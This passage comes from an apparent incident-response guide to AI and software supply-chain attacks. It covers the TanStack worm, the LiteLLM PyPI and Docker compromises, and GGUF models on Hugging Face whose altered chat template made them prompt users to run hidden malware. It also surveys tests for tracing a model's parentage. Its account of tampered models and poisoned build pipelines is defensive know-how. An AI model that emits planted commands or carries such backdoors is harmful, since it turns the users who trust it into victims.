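Public registries hold few of these records. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 152,246 of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025, namely those with at least one "like" and their ancestors. Jewitt and colleagues could link only 39,942 of them (26%) to a training dataset, even counting datasets that only an ancestor named.

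Nearly a fifth of the distinct dataset names that Jewitt and colleagues found did not lead to any dataset on the site. Even when a name does lead to a dataset, it usually doesn't identify which version the developer used.

Information also disappears as datasets and models move downstream. Permissive licences require people to pass on copyright notices, but only 27.6% of models trained on properly labelled datasets kept the dataset's notice, and only 5.75% of applications using properly labelled models kept the model's notice. People who drop a required notice are unlikely to pass on voluntary provenance records more reliably.

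Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories of quantised models in GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers. Of the 198 that contained usable files, none recorded the environment the publisher used for the conversion, partly because GGUF has no field for it, and 19 named the version of the conversion tool. In 148 cases the original weights and any calibration data were available, so only a short note about the conversion was missing. By comparison, Debian, a version of Linux, can rebuild more than 96% of its packages bit for bit after a decade of work.

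A deployer can do little about information that outside developers leave out, but it can compute digests and save the model's page when it downloads the model. At that point, the work takes minutes and the page still exists.

### The code around the model

A model's answers also depend on the software around it. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, changed what fifteen deployed models returned to users by editing the surrounding script and settings file, without changing the weights. Legitimate edits can have the same effect. If an engineer changes the chat template so that the model no longer receives the insurer's instructions, the claims sorter will behave differently even though its weights still match their digest.

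The records should also cover runtime libraries, the software that loads a model or passes requests to it, because attackers can compromise them. In early 2026, attackers published a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a library for calling models from different suppliers.

The simplest solution is to treat everything that goes into service together as one release. The release record lists the digests of the weights, tokenizer, chat template, instructions, wrapper scripts and settings files, and the exact version of every library. If the claims sorter starts behaving oddly on Tuesday, an engineer can compare Tuesday's release with Monday's and may find that only the template changed. The insurer has to sign the release because a supplier's signature cannot cover scripts that the insurer wrote.

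### The TanStack worm

None of these records proves that an artifact is safe. In the May 2026 attack mentioned earlier, a worm (a self-spreading program) published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages with valid attestations. The packages belonged to TanStack, a family of free JavaScript libraries for building websites. TanStack's own account, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, gives the sequence of events in UTC.

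On the morning of 11 May, the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code on GitHub. A workflow automatically built the proposal to measure its size, and the build ran the attacker's code. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded components that the release workflow also used. The attacker then withdrew the visible change, but the malicious files stayed there.

At 19:15 a maintainer approved an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the poisoned cache, and the malware read the machine's memory and took the temporary token that proved the workflow's identity. It used the token to publish directly to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, at 19:20 and again at 19:26. TanStack's tests failed both times and the workflow skipped its normal publishing step, but the malware did not need that step.

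The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch. Kurmi (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, reported that they met SLSA Build Level 3, and others repeated this. The SLSA project disputes it, saying that npm's attestations meet Level 2 and that a true Level 3 platform would have stopped this attack by preventing one build from poisoning another's cache. Even Level 3 would show only that a platform had faithfully built the code it received, which could itself be malicious.

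A customer who checked that the packages came from the expected workflow would therefore have accepted them. SLSA suggests instead raising an alert whenever a package is published during a workflow run that fails, as both runs that published the malware did. TanStack had no alerts on publishing and learned of the attack from an outside researcher at about 19:50. The researcher's first list contained 14 of the 42 compromised packages. Even TanStack, the publisher, needed about an hour to identify them all. It scanned all 295 of its packages and confirmed the full number at about 21:00.

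For customers, the most useful records were installation logs and lockfiles, which list the exact version of every package a project installed. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of TanStack's security advisory, says that installing a bad version ran code that stole passwords and keys. It tells users to delete the lockfile and reinstall. They should save a copy first, because it may be the best evidence of which version they had.

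The advisory also recommends auditing automated builds that installed TanStack packages between 19:20 and 19:30. That window is too short because npm's rules prevented TanStack from withdrawing most of the bad versions, which other packages depended on, and npm took hours to remove the files itself. Elsewhere the advisory treats any installation of a bad version that day as a compromise, which is safer. Grafana Labs, a software company also hit by the attack, gave outside investigators direct access to query its logs, which is much faster than having staff export files on request.

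### Replacing a signing key

At OpenAI, the worm infected two employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026) says that the attackers stole a limited set of credentials from code repositories that the two employees could open. Those repositories contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had altered its software or misused the certificates, but it had to replace them because a thief could have used them to pass off malware as an OpenAI app.

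OpenAI isolated the infected machines, replaced the credentials in the affected repositories and began signing its apps with new certificates. On macOS, it also arranged to block new notarisations under the old certificate. Notarisation is Apple's check of an app before release. By default, macOS blocks apps that lack it, so a fake app signed with the stolen certificate would not open unless the user overrode the warning.

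This contained most of the danger, but the old certificate still had to be revoked. Revoking it immediately would have made macOS block new downloads and first launches of genuine apps signed with it, so OpenAI gave Mac users until 12 June to update and said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse. A month's delay was reasonable only because the block on notarisation was already in place.

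OpenAI had just been through the same process after the Axios compromise, when it replaced its macOS certificate as a precaution and set a deadline of 8 May, three days before the TanStack attack. It had also begun introducing protections such as a minimum release age for packages, but the two infected devices had not yet received them.

An organisation that may have to replace a signing key needs to know everything the key has signed, and when. OpenAI checked its past notarisations for apps it had not submitted. Model publishers can check Sigstore's public log in the same way, because an entry they do not recognise suggests that someone else has signed in their name. Sigstore's temporary keys leave less for a thief to steal later, but the TanStack attacker got around this by stealing a token while it was still valid.

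The organisation also has to find every system that trusts the old key, including some that belong to customers. Many companies let staff open only approved apps. OpenAI told companies that identify its Mac apps by certificate fingerprint to update their settings. Those that use its Apple team number, which had not changed, might not need to act.

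## Finding everywhere a compromised component was used

On 24 March 2026, thousands of organisations had to run the same forward trace at once. Attackers had published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for calling models from different suppliers, and its users had to find out whether they had installed one. The registry, the maintainers and the engineer who discovered the attack published their timings, so outsiders can reconstruct much of the day almost minute by minute.

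The attackers got in through Trivy, an open-source security scanner. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that its automated build used Trivy without pinning the version. A compromised copy ran during a scan and could read the credentials LiteLLM used to publish releases. The attackers then uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. Both stole passwords and keys, but 1.82.7 did so only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, an optional part that relays requests for many users. Version 1.82.8 did so whenever Python started, even for a program that never used LiteLLM.

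### Forty minutes or three hours

Published accounts differ on how long people could download the two versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack*, by FutureSearch, the AI company whose engineer discovered the attack, gives 46 minutes, ending when PyPI quarantined the package (blocked downloads while staff investigated). PyPI's *Incident Report* gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026), by the security company Snyk, gives about three hours.

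| Time (UTC) | Event | Since first upload |
|---|---|---|
| 10:39 | Version 1.82.7 appears on PyPI | 0 |
| 10:52 | Version 1.82.8 appears | 13 min |
| 11:25 | Quarantine, according to FutureSearch | 46 min |
| 11:58 | FutureSearch's engineer emails PyPI | 1 h 19 min |
| About 13:11 | Quarantine, according to PyPI | 2 h 32 min |
| About 13:38 | Quarantine, according to Snyk | 2 h 59 min |
| 15:27 | Deletion, according to Snyk | 4 h 48 min |
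| 16:00 | Time by which Dholakia and Jaff say deletion was complete | 5 h 21 min |
| 27 March | LiteLLM publishes a list of checked versions | 3 days |
| 30 March | LiteLLM announces a clean new release, 1.83.0 | 6 days |

The two shortest figures are almost certainly wrong. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), a log of its engineer Callum McMahon's investigation, shows that he could still get version 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58, half an hour after the supposed quarantine. He emailed PyPI in the same minute. PyPI says the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Counting from 10:39 puts that report at exactly 11:58 and the quarantine at about 13:11. Snyk's time is probably half an hour late.

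The correction means people have to search more widely. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions up to 11:25, when it thought the danger had ended. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period. On those figures, about three in five downloads happened after 11:25.

A drill can produce the same confusion unless the organiser writes down which events start and stop each clock. PyPI's quarantine came 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, but 1 hour and 12 minutes after the first report. If the clocks start with the report, as they do for the insurer, the second figure applies.

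Neither figure measures containment at an organisation that had already installed the package, because the quarantine did not affect copies already on people's machines. The contain clock for such an organisation should also keep running until none of its internal package stores can supply the bad version again.

Many deployers also learned of the attack late. The advisory reproduced in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026) entered the public vulnerability database at 16:15, more than four hours after McMahon's email. A company that relied on automatic alerts from that database would have started its search then. LiteLLM's GitHub page was no help for part of the day, because the attackers controlled a maintainer's account. According to Snyk, they used it to close the public report of the attack, and flooded the discussion with 88 comments from 73 accounts in 102 seconds.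 An organiser could have an outside researcher deliver the drill's notice and see whether the team acts on it while the supplier's page shows nothing wrong.

### Who received the bad versions

FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, of which 2,054 (88%) had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases. Of all the packages, 59% specified only a minimum version, so the installer could choose the newest, 12% set no limit, and 16% set a maximum high enough to allow the malicious releases. Only 9% pinned a safe version, and 3% set a maximum low enough to exclude the malicious releases.

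The 88% figure assumes that someone installed each package afresh that morning. A developer with an older lockfile would still have received the older version of LiteLLM. PyPI estimated from actual downloads that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and fetched the latest version, which is a better guide to how people install it. FutureSearch's count also leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM through another package, so the number of packages that could have brought it in is higher than 2,054.

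An indirect dependency can bypass a version pin, as happened on McMahon's laptop. His project used LiteLLM 1.70.4 and excluded versions from 1.77.3 onwards, so it was safe. However, his code editor started a plugin that also needed LiteLLM, and at 10:58 the plugin's installer fetched version 1.82.8, six minutes after the attackers had uploaded it. A bug in the malware then started some 11,000 processes and froze the machine. He might not have investigated otherwise. He began tracing backward at 11:13 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and had found the malicious file by 11:40, although Claude Code's output at first described the processes as harmless.

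People who ran LiteLLM from its official prebuilt Docker image were not affected. LiteLLM had pinned the image's dependencies, and the image did not use the compromised packages from PyPI. Starting a container from an existing image also doesn't normally install anything new. Anyone who built their own image that day without pinning LiteLLM's version could have installed a compromised package.

It would be a mistake for a response plan to assume that official images are safe. When attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October 2026, they reached its images too. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a key that LiteLLM accidentally published in May and never revoked. The attackers used the key to take control of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories and made its release system build version 1.107.0 from malicious code. The official system also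 signed the result, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, and several movable Docker tags, including "latest", pointed to it. As with TanStack, the valid signature did not protect users, but pinning to an earlier image would have kept the malware out.

The October attack also has two containment times, about 1 hour and 43 minutes for PyPI and 2 hours and 40 minutes for the Docker images. The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC. PyPI releases were frozen by 13:23, but the images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry.

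Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) had titled LiteLLM's notice *Contained* by 20:30 that evening, but the attack was not contained for the victims. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads and says the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. An organisation that spends its first day compiling a perfect list of machines before it replaces passwords may be too late.

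### The audit of older releases

After the March attack, LiteLLM first advised users to use version 1.82.6 or earlier. On 27 March, it published the results of an audit of each release.

1. They downloaded the file that users would have received and computed its SHA-256 digest. A customer can compute the digest of their own copy and confirm that it is the one the maintainers examined.
2. They searched it for known indicators of compromise, which are traces such as file names and web addresses that investigators have linked to the malware. This is quick but finds only malware that someone has already described.
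3. They compared its contents with the commit in LiteLLM's public source code from which the release should have come. This can expose malware that nobody has seen before. It would have exposed version 1.82.8, which contained a file that existed nowhere in the source.

Comparing a release with its source would not reveal malicious code that an attacker had put into the source itself, because the two would match. LiteLLM therefore also checked that nobody had pushed malicious code to the main branch, and an outside company, Veria Labs, reviewed the last 20 versions.

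The published list contains 20 PyPI releases and 20 Docker images, and all 40 passed. LiteLLM says the audit covered every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, but the PyPI list goes back only to 1.81.3. McMahon's version, 1.70.4, is on neither list. LiteLLM had assured people with older versions that they were unaffected, but hadn't given them a digest to compare.

A model publisher could copy the first two checks. The third works for a chat template or script that has a source commit to compare it with, but not for trained weights, which have no source commit.

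### What the search script missed

LiteLLM also posted two scripts, contributed by a community member, for searching build logs, the text records of automated builds. One is for GitHub and the other for GitLab. Each script lists an organisation's projects, selects the jobs that ran during a certain period, downloads their logs and searches for LiteLLM followed by either bad version number.

By default, the scripts examine jobs from 08:00 to 12:44 UTC on the day someone runs them. LiteLLM advises treating installations between 10:39 and 16:00 on 24 March as suspect, so the default period leaves out the last 3 hours and 16 minutes. PyPI was still supplying the bad versions for nearly half an hour of that time. Someone who ran a script unchanged on 25 March would have searched the wrong day. LiteLLM tells users to adjust the period if they run a script later, but someone who ran it on the evening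 of 24 March would have had no reason to.

The scripts have two less obvious gaps. They skip a log without warning if it is missing or the user lacks permission to read it, so the job looks the same as one that passed. They also match only a single hyphen or equals sign between the name and the version. This catches "litellm-1.82.8", which the standard installer, pip, writes in its logs, but misses "litellm==1.82.8", which a newer installer, uv, uses. In FutureSearch's count, uv accounted for 8,901 of the 32,464 downloads of version 1.82.8.

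Before relying on the script, a team can catch all of this by planting a harmless log entry with the bad version number in each format and running the script. The results should have three categories: found, not found and could not check. Without the third, "not found" may only mean that somebody deleted the logs.

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) suggests also searching for services listed under 1.82.6, the last good version, because some may have updated since the inventory was taken. It recommends separating machines where the package was only present from those where its code probably ran. This helps a team decide what to do first, especially with version 1.82.7, but Datadog warns against treating a machine as safe unless someone can prove that the code never ran.

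### Mercor and its customers

Some of the damage reached companies through a supplier. Mercor recruits experts to help train AI models and provides training data to developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It confirmed a major data breach in early April, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Mercor said it was one of thousands of firms affected by the LiteLLM compromise, The Record reported in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

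The Next Web (2026) reported that by 4 April Meta had paused its work with Mercor, that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating, and that a class action covered more than 40,000 people. The attackers may have obtained details of how Mercor's customers train their models. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, but was by then in talks to double its valuation.

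Meta could have searched all its own machines, found no copy of LiteLLM, and still had its information stolen. A forward trace therefore has to include suppliers that hold the organisation's data, and the organisation can only check their systems by asking them. It should ask within the first hour, because answers may take days. Mercor's case also shows that a rollback can achieve little after a theft. Replacing a bad version of LiteLLM takes minutes, but it can't get copied data back.

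The full extent took much longer to emerge. In August, almost five months after the attack, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

### A model that became dangerous after the download

A version number was enough to identify the malware in LiteLLM. But a model's publisher can replace a file without changing its name, so a team also needs to know which revision it downloaded, as a case from November 2026 shows.

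*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models in GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers. The five had 2,428 downloads in total, but the number of victims may be smaller because one person can download a model several times. A scan can find only the kinds of tampering it is designed to detect.

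In the largest campaign, the attacker published two models with a malicious Windows program hidden after the weights in each file. Software that runs GGUF models ignores anything there, so the models worked normally and the program did nothing. On 26 November, the attacker changed the chat template in both files so that the models began their answers with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it.

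Anyone who downloaded one of these models before the change and kept that file has the hidden program but not the template that activates it, while anyone who downloaded it afterwards has both. A computer that fetches the model by name each time it starts may have replaced a dormant copy with an active one without its owner noticing. The team should delete every copy, starting with the active ones, and ask the users of those active copies whether they ran the command.

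In GGUF, the template is part of the same file as the weights, so the change also gave each model a new digest. A notice that lists only the latest digest would miss the earlier copies. It should list the digest of every revision the attacker published and when each became available. The commit hash in the deployer's download log shows which revision a machine received. If the log has only a date, and that date is 26 November, the team should assume that the copy is active.

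Testing the model's answers would not have helped before the change, because the hidden program did not affect them. The weights also stayed the same throughout. Düzgün offers a tool that finds the extra data and rebuilds the file without it, leaving the weights unchanged.

### How a bad model spreads through other models

People who download a model often publish something made from it. Removing the original from the registry does not remove these derivatives, and most of them have different digests from the original.

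| What someone makes | Same digest as the original? | What it can inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror (an exact re-upload) | Yes | Everything, including hidden data |
| Quantised copy | No | Altered behaviour, and often the chat template |
| Fine-tune | No | Altered behaviour, and often the chat template |
| Merge | No | Altered behaviour, possibly weakened |

Whether a malicious change spreads depends on where the attacker hid it. A program added to the end of a GGUF file survives in a mirror, but it would normally disappear when someone quantises the model, because the conversion tool writes a new file from the weights and settings. The tool will usually copy a malicious template, because the template is one of those settings. A change to the weights can survive all four routes.

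Merging makes the outcome hardest to predict. If an attacker raised a weight by 0.04 and a developer averages the altered model with a clean one, the merged model keeps an increase of 0.02. Averaging halves every change the attacker made, but it doesn't necessarily halve the effect on behaviour. A backdoor might stop working or survive intact, and only tests on the merged model can show which.

The small text-sentiment classifier mentioned earlier had 24 known fine-tuned descendants. Suppose people published three quantised copies of each descendant. With the original, that would make 97 models (1 + 24 + 72). If somebody then mirrored them all, there would be 194, and a search for the original's digest would find only the original and its mirror. In cases like this, the team needs records of which model came from which to find the rest.

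### An order for the search

Before searching, the team should write down every bad version and digest, and the earliest time anyone could have obtained one. It should not base the end of the search period on when the registry removed the files, because an internal copy can keep spreading afterwards. The team should run the quickest searches first and isolate each affected system as soon as it finds one.

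1. **Lockfiles.** The team searches every project for the bad versions, including old branches and earlier revisions of each lockfile. For models, it searches the settings files that name a model and its commit hash. This can take minutes. It misses projects without a lockfile and anything that people install outside a project, such as McMahon's editor plugin.

2. **Build logs.** These show what automated builds installed, whatever their settings files asked for. The team misses builds whose logs have expired, and logs may not name the version. The log from McMahon's editor recorded a download of LiteLLM and the installation of 77 packages, but no version number.

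3. **Caches.** Installers keep copies of what they download, and many companies run an internal registry that does the same for everyone. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) advises users to empty these caches so that the malware does not return from them. McMahon had already deleted the malicious files when he reopened his editor and triggered the package again. An empty cache proves nothing, because it may have held the bad version last week.

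4. **Container images.** The team examines what is inside each stored image and running container. Tags are not enough, since "latest" pointed to a malicious LiteLLM image for part of one day in October and to clean ones before and after. This step misses images that someone ran and then deleted, as well as copies that customers took away.

5. **Laptops.** Staff keep packages in many separate folders and often download models for a quick test. A central management tool can search for digests and file names on every company machine that is switched on. It misses personal computers, external drives and the laptop of anyone on holiday, so the team has to repeat this search over the following weeks.

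6. **Derived models.** Starting from every affected model it has found, the team follows its training and conversion records to fine-tunes, merges and quantised copies, and then repeats the first five steps for each of those. It misses any model whose maker did not record the parent.

In a drill, the organiser can calculate trace completeness for each step to see where planted copies were missed. The last step will often be the weakest, because when nobody recorded a model's parent, the remaining evidence is in the model itself.

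## Establishing what a model was built from when records are missing

Suppose the insurer's search finds a model nobody can account for on a branch-office server. The folder contains weights and a tokenizer, the employee who put them there has left, and the digest matches nothing in the registry's notice. The team needs to know whether this model descends from the altered one. Researchers have developed tests for this that examine the model itself. The tests are much more reliable with access to the weights than through an API, and all of them need something from the suspected parent. The team should therefore store one copy of the compromised model securely before deleting the rest.

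### How fine-tuning leaves the parent visible

A language model is a stack of layers, each containing thousands of hidden units. Each unit combines the layer's inputs using its own weights. Before training, the developer's software sets these weights to random numbers, which largely determine what each unit learns to respond to. Two developers who train the same design on the same data may therefore get similar units in different positions.

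Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights instead of random ones and usually changes each one only slightly. Unit 5 in the fine-tuned model, for example, still resembles unit 5 in the parent more than it resembles any other unit. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) bases a statistical test on this resemblance.

1. For one layer, the software compares every unit in the first model with every unit in the second.
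2. It pairs the units off so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. It checks whether the partners sit in the same positions, unit 1 with unit 1 and so on.
4. It calculates a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this close if the two models had been trained independently.
5. It repeats this for the other layers and combines the p-values into one.

With five units there are 120 possible pairings, so a perfect match in position would happen by chance once in 120 times, a p-value of about 0.008. A layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 such units, so p-values for real models can be extremely small.

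Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs among 21 models that share the design of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama, and it identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the number Meta used for the original, and the test still clearly linked the two. To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two models of the same design on the same dataset from different random starts, and the test did not link them.

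Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the first test by shuffling the units. If each unit keeps its connections, the model's answers don't change, but the positions no longer match. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a second test that doesn't depend on position. In most current designs, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and a shuffle has to move both together. The second test pairs the two models' units twice, once using each set, and checks whether the pairings agree. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results looked like chance on the 141 unrelated pairs of models and were close to zero on every related pair. It still found the link when the researchers replaced one layer's units and trained the replacements from scratch, which they tried on each of a model's 32 layers in turn. It can also compare models of different sizes, and it identified which layers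 Meta kept when it cut Llama 3.1 8B down to the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2.

A response team can run such comparisons with the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool that the network-equipment company Cisco released in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), it compares two models' design, tokenizers and weights to assess whether they share an origin.

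The insurer wants to know whether a branch-office model was built from the attacker's upload. Zhu and colleagues' tests can show that two models share an origin, but they do not distinguish a parent from a sibling. Because the attacker's upload is closely related to the developer's clean original, a branch-office model fine-tuned from the clean version would match both.

An engineer who has both the original and the altered version can also check whether the attacker's changes appear in the branch-office model. Suppose a weight is 0.310 in the original, 0.350 in the altered version and 0.347 in the branch-office model. That one match isn't proof, since fine-tuning could have moved the weight there. But if thousands of the attacker's changes reappear in the same direction, the model almost certainly came from the altered version.

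### Rebuilding a family tree

When many models have no record of their origins, the team can try to work out at once how they are all related. For example, it might find three related models and measure how far apart their weights are.

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| A and B | 2 |
| A and C | 3 |
| B and C | 5 |

The shortest set of links connecting A, B and C joins A to B and A to C. This gives the shape of the tree but not its direction. A could be the parent of both B and C, or the middle of a chain that starts at either B or C.

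*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) adds a direction score, calculated from the weights of each pair of models, to decide which came first. The method recovered three of the four links between five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose model pages describe their history. It got the direction of the fourth link right, but the distance was misleading.

They also had to reverse the direction score, because these versions were successive improvements of a general model rather than specialised offshoots. Someone working without records may not know which kind of training took place. Upload dates are a useful check, because a child cannot be older than its parent. A merged model will not fit in the tree, because it has more than one parent and the tree allows only one.

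If a single wrong link in the tree separates a compromised model from its children, the forward trace in an incident will miss everything below that point. The tree is therefore best used to decide which pairs of models to examine more closely.

### When the team can only ask questions

The insurer may also use a supplier's chatbot and suspect that the supplier built it on the compromised model. The team can then compare only the chatbot's answers, because it does not have the weights.

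*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares the first token that each model produces after the same random prompts. Even unrelated models often agree, so the test also needs control models, which are similar models known not to be the parent. Suppose the chatbot agrees with the compromised model on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest of ten controls on 540. If the two true rates were equal, a gap that large would arise by chance about 0.015% of the time. The threshold is normally 5%, but making ten comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, so the strictest threshold falls to 0.5%. The result is well below that.

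Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on more than 600 models, none with more than 4 billion weights. Of the parents it identified, 90% to 95% were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the derived models. On the larger of their two collections, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of derived models found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of identified parents that were correct from 95% to 92%. With more prompts, the test began to pick up faint similarities between models that were not derived from each other.

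The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the parents named in that collection were correct. A team testing a medical chatbot should therefore include other medical models among its controls, or it may conclude that two models share ancestry when they only share a subject.

Even a tiny p-value can wrongly suggest that one model was built from another. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, applied the test to two models from Pythia, a research family, that had been trained separately on nearly the same text. The two agreed on 79.8% of prompts, while one of them agreed with a fine-tuned version of itself on only 77.1%. The test gave a p-value of about 1 in 100,000, although neither model was built from the other. The calculation was sound, but it showed only that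 the two models were more alike than the controls, which similar training data can also cause.

#### Shared mistakes

A newer test compares models' wrong answers, as teachers do to catch copying, because shared wrong answers are more telling than shared right ones. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and puts each to the suspected parent model with the options in four different orders. It keeps 40 questions on which the parent picks the same wrong answer in at least three of the four orders and an unrelated model seldom picks that answer. The model under investigation then receives the 40 questions in the same four orders. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B gave its parent's wrong answer on 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen model did so on 10.

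Across 770 pairs from 56 models, Stemma found 87.8% of related pairs while wrongly linking 1% of unrelated ones. At the same false positive rate, Nikolić and colleagues' test found 19.4%. Part of that difference came from the format of the questions. Half of the suspected parents received plain text, while most suspected descendants received chat messages. For those parents, Nikolić and colleagues' test found 2% of related pairs. For the parents that received chat messages, it found 32.7% and Stemma found 85.7%. When all the models received plain text, the best competing test found 81.6% and Stemma found 89.8%.

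Stemma also worked when the researchers changed the suspect model's instructions or gave it documents to consult, as suppliers often do. However, its error rate is uncertain because the trial had only 672 unrelated pairs. A rate of 1% corresponds to six or seven mistakes, so one difficult family of models could have changed it noticeably.

#### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test avoids the problem of similar data by using the order of training examples. Models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle their training examples, so a model trained separately should not remember the later part of another model's training order any better. The test measures how well the suspect model predicts each example and checks whether it does better on examples that came later in the suspected parent's training.

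The effect is weak. In the experiments, the correlation between predictability and position was typically between 0.001 and 0.1, where 1 would be a perfect match. With a million examples, chance alone produces correlations of around 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is about ten times what chance would explain. The same correlation would be undetectable with only a hundred examples.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested just over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose developers publish the training data and its order. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most 1 in 100 million. The test effectively missed three small models, but fine-tuning had made those models much worse at predicting ordinary text.

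The test also exposed an apparent error in a published record. According to its documentation, a widely used 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates, but the test strongly suggests that it was trained on the version with duplicates. A team that relied on the documentation to trace which models were trained on either version would have reached the wrong conclusion about this one.

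Few outsiders can run the test, because most developers don't publish their training data, let alone its order. In an incident, the insurer would have to ask the developer of the compromised model to run the test. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a reluctant developer could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

| Test | What the team needs | Effort for one suspect |
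|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | The weights of both models | No queries |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Query access to both models and to the controls | 500 to 3,000 prompts to each model |
| Zhang and colleagues | The suspected parent's token probabilities and query access to the suspect | 160 questions in 38 seconds, after 4.5 minutes of preparation |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The suspected parent's training examples in order, and query access to the suspect | About 64 million tokens, or $179 at the May 2025 price of a small OpenAI model |

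Nikolić and colleagues reached the low end of their range by choosing prompts on which the known models disagree. All three query tests use few enough resources to run in a drill, but obtaining what the table's second column lists is harder.

### What Cisco found behind the labels

A publisher's name often doesn't show a model's full ancestry. NVIDIA, for example, built some of its Nemotron models on its own weights, some on Meta's Llama and some on Qwen. *Models don’t have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Cisco and the company VAIL, examines whether the Qwen ancestry is still detectable after NVIDIA's further training.

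The researchers used Cisco's Model Provenance Kit to compare weights across a catalogue of 184 models, and VAIL's software to compare how 1,159 models respond to fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, they counted how many Qwen models were among the 15 most similar models in Cisco's catalogue and among the 100 most similar in VAIL's.

| Documented source of the weights | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL |
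|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Share expected from the catalogue alone | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both tools put the groups in the order the documentation implies. When Chang and colleagues shuffled the models among the groups 100,000 times, a trend as strong as the real one almost never appeared. But the study did not uncover any hidden parents. NVIDIA had already disclosed the Qwen ancestry, and the researchers used those disclosures to sort the models into groups.

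The two groups also overlap heavily, which the averages don't show. In Cisco's catalogue, the Qwen share of a model's neighbours ranged from 7% to 33% both for models built on Qwen and for those built on NVIDIA's own weights. An engineer who found that 20% of an unexplained model's neighbours were Qwen models could not tell which group it belonged to. Comparing the model directly with one suspected parent may work better than counting neighbours.

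VAIL's tool placed even NVIDIA's own models closer to Qwen than expected by chance. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain the resemblance, but so could differences between the catalogues. Cisco therefore requires more than similarity scores to declare one model the parent of another: documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of the model files, or an authoritative outside analysis. It describes the scores as "evidence for further inquiry, not automatic proof of risk".

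### Merged, disguised and distilled models

Merging makes it harder to tell which models in a family contributed to the result. Developers usually average the weights of models that share a base, because their units are then in the same positions. If one of three merged models was compromised, a weight test will link the result to all three, to their base and to every other model built from that base, including those that weren't merged. The team can look for the attacker's particular changes, but averaging will have made them fainter.

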